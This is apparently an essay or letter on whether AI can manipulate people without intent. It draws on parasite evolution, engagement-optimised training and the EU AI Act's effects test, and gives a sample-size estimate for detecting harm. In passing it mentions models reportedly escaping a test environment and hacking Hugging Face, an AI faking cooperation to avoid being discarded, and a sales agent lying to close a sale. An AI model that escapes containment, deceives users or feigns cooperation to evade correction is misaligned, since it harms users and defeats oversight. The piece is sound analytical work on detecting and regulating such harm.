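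Boudry is right that self-copying alone does not make AI feral in the evolutionary sense. One reader of the essay pointed to an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That was a serious containment failure, but blind selection would also require copies that vary, pass on their differences and compete over many generations.

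Manipulation without intent requires much less than that. Darwin recognized an intermediate process called unconscious selection, in which people favor certain animals and change the breed without planning to. A company that keeps whichever version of a feed brings users back does something similar. It aims for profit but may not know that the winning version works by making people anxious. The tobacco comparison fits a company that knows how its product keeps people using it, while a company that doesn't know is more like the market that charged for tokens and got wrong answers.

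Boudry's point about stakes also applies less well to training than to use. An individual chatbot gains nothing by deceiving a user, but if a company trains it on users' ratings, training tends to keep the parameter changes that earn approval, including any that work by deception. People run this process, so they remain responsible for it and can change what it rewards.

Rana and Singh (2026) say in another letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, that regulators need measurable criteria for telling the two scenarios apart. They propose checking whether a system can copy itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist and vary, what selects among the variants, and what outside resources it can reach. They list engagement among the possible selection pressures. An ordinary feed would meet that criterion without being able to copy itself, so it could manipulate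 people while remaining in the breeder scenario.

### AI that may have goals

The comparison with parasites can also mislead in the opposite direction, by suggesting that AI has no goals. Unlike an infected mantid, many AI agents now seem to pursue outcomes rather than follow cues, because they try another way when one fails. Lo and Zhao describe how OpenAI set roughly 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. The agents tried different approaches, shared their findings and built on the promising ones. They had a solution after about 88 hours, then spent 17 hours putting it into a form a computer could check.

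Boudry does not think such behavior shows that AI has goals of its own, because animals have lasting drives tied to their survival, while AI systems have narrow targets that people give them. The distinction is reasonable, but a narrow target is enough for intentional manipulation. An AI sales agent whose only target is to close a sale could work out that a lie would help, even if it had no drive to survive.

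Boudry and Friederich also discuss AI that understands how people select it. If such an AI were already selfish, it could pretend to be cooperative to avoid being discarded. They point out that this does not explain where the selfishness would come from. Still, developers have strong incentives to build systems that understand their own situation, because such systems will be more capable.

Parasites manipulate their hosts without being able to plan, so they give a lower bound on what selection can do. An AI system that can plan might do the same things and more. But this bound doesn't apply to how much any particular system will manipulate people. Unlike a virus, a chatbot trained to be honest might recognize a chance to manipulate someone and decline it.

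### Testing effects and testing intent

If manipulation can occur without intent, a law that required proof of intent would miss some of it. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act had this weakness. It would have banned certain systems that use subliminal techniques "in order to" distort a person's behavior. Article 5 of the final Act, which has applied since February 2, 2025, covers systems that use such techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behavior.

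For the ban to apply, the system must also use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

The word "purposefully" makes intent partly relevant again. A company might argue that flattery was an accident of training and so not a purposeful technique. The Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, weaken this defense by stating that a company need not have intended the significant harm its manipulative practice caused.

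Testing for effects means comparing people who use a system with similar people who use a different version or none, as biologists compare infected and uninfected hosts. Averages can hide a great deal, though. Suppose 1 percent of people would normally make some harmful decision, and a chatbot raises this to 11 percent among a vulnerable 2 percent of users while leaving everyone else unaffected. The overall rate rises only from 1 to 1.2 percent. By a common rule of thumb, a study needs about

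16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference *d*, where *p* is the average of the two rates. For all users, this comes to about 43,500 people per group. For vulnerable users alone, it is about 90. Researchers should therefore look for the people most likely to be affected, though they could not ethically expose them to a serious risk and might have to begin with simulated users.

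Tests of intent still help predict what a system will do next. If a chatbot flatters people only because flattery earned approval in training, retraining it without that reward may be enough to stop the flattery. If it is pursuing a sale, it may switch from flattery to false urgency. Researchers can test for this by blocking the method they have found and seeing whether the system tries another.
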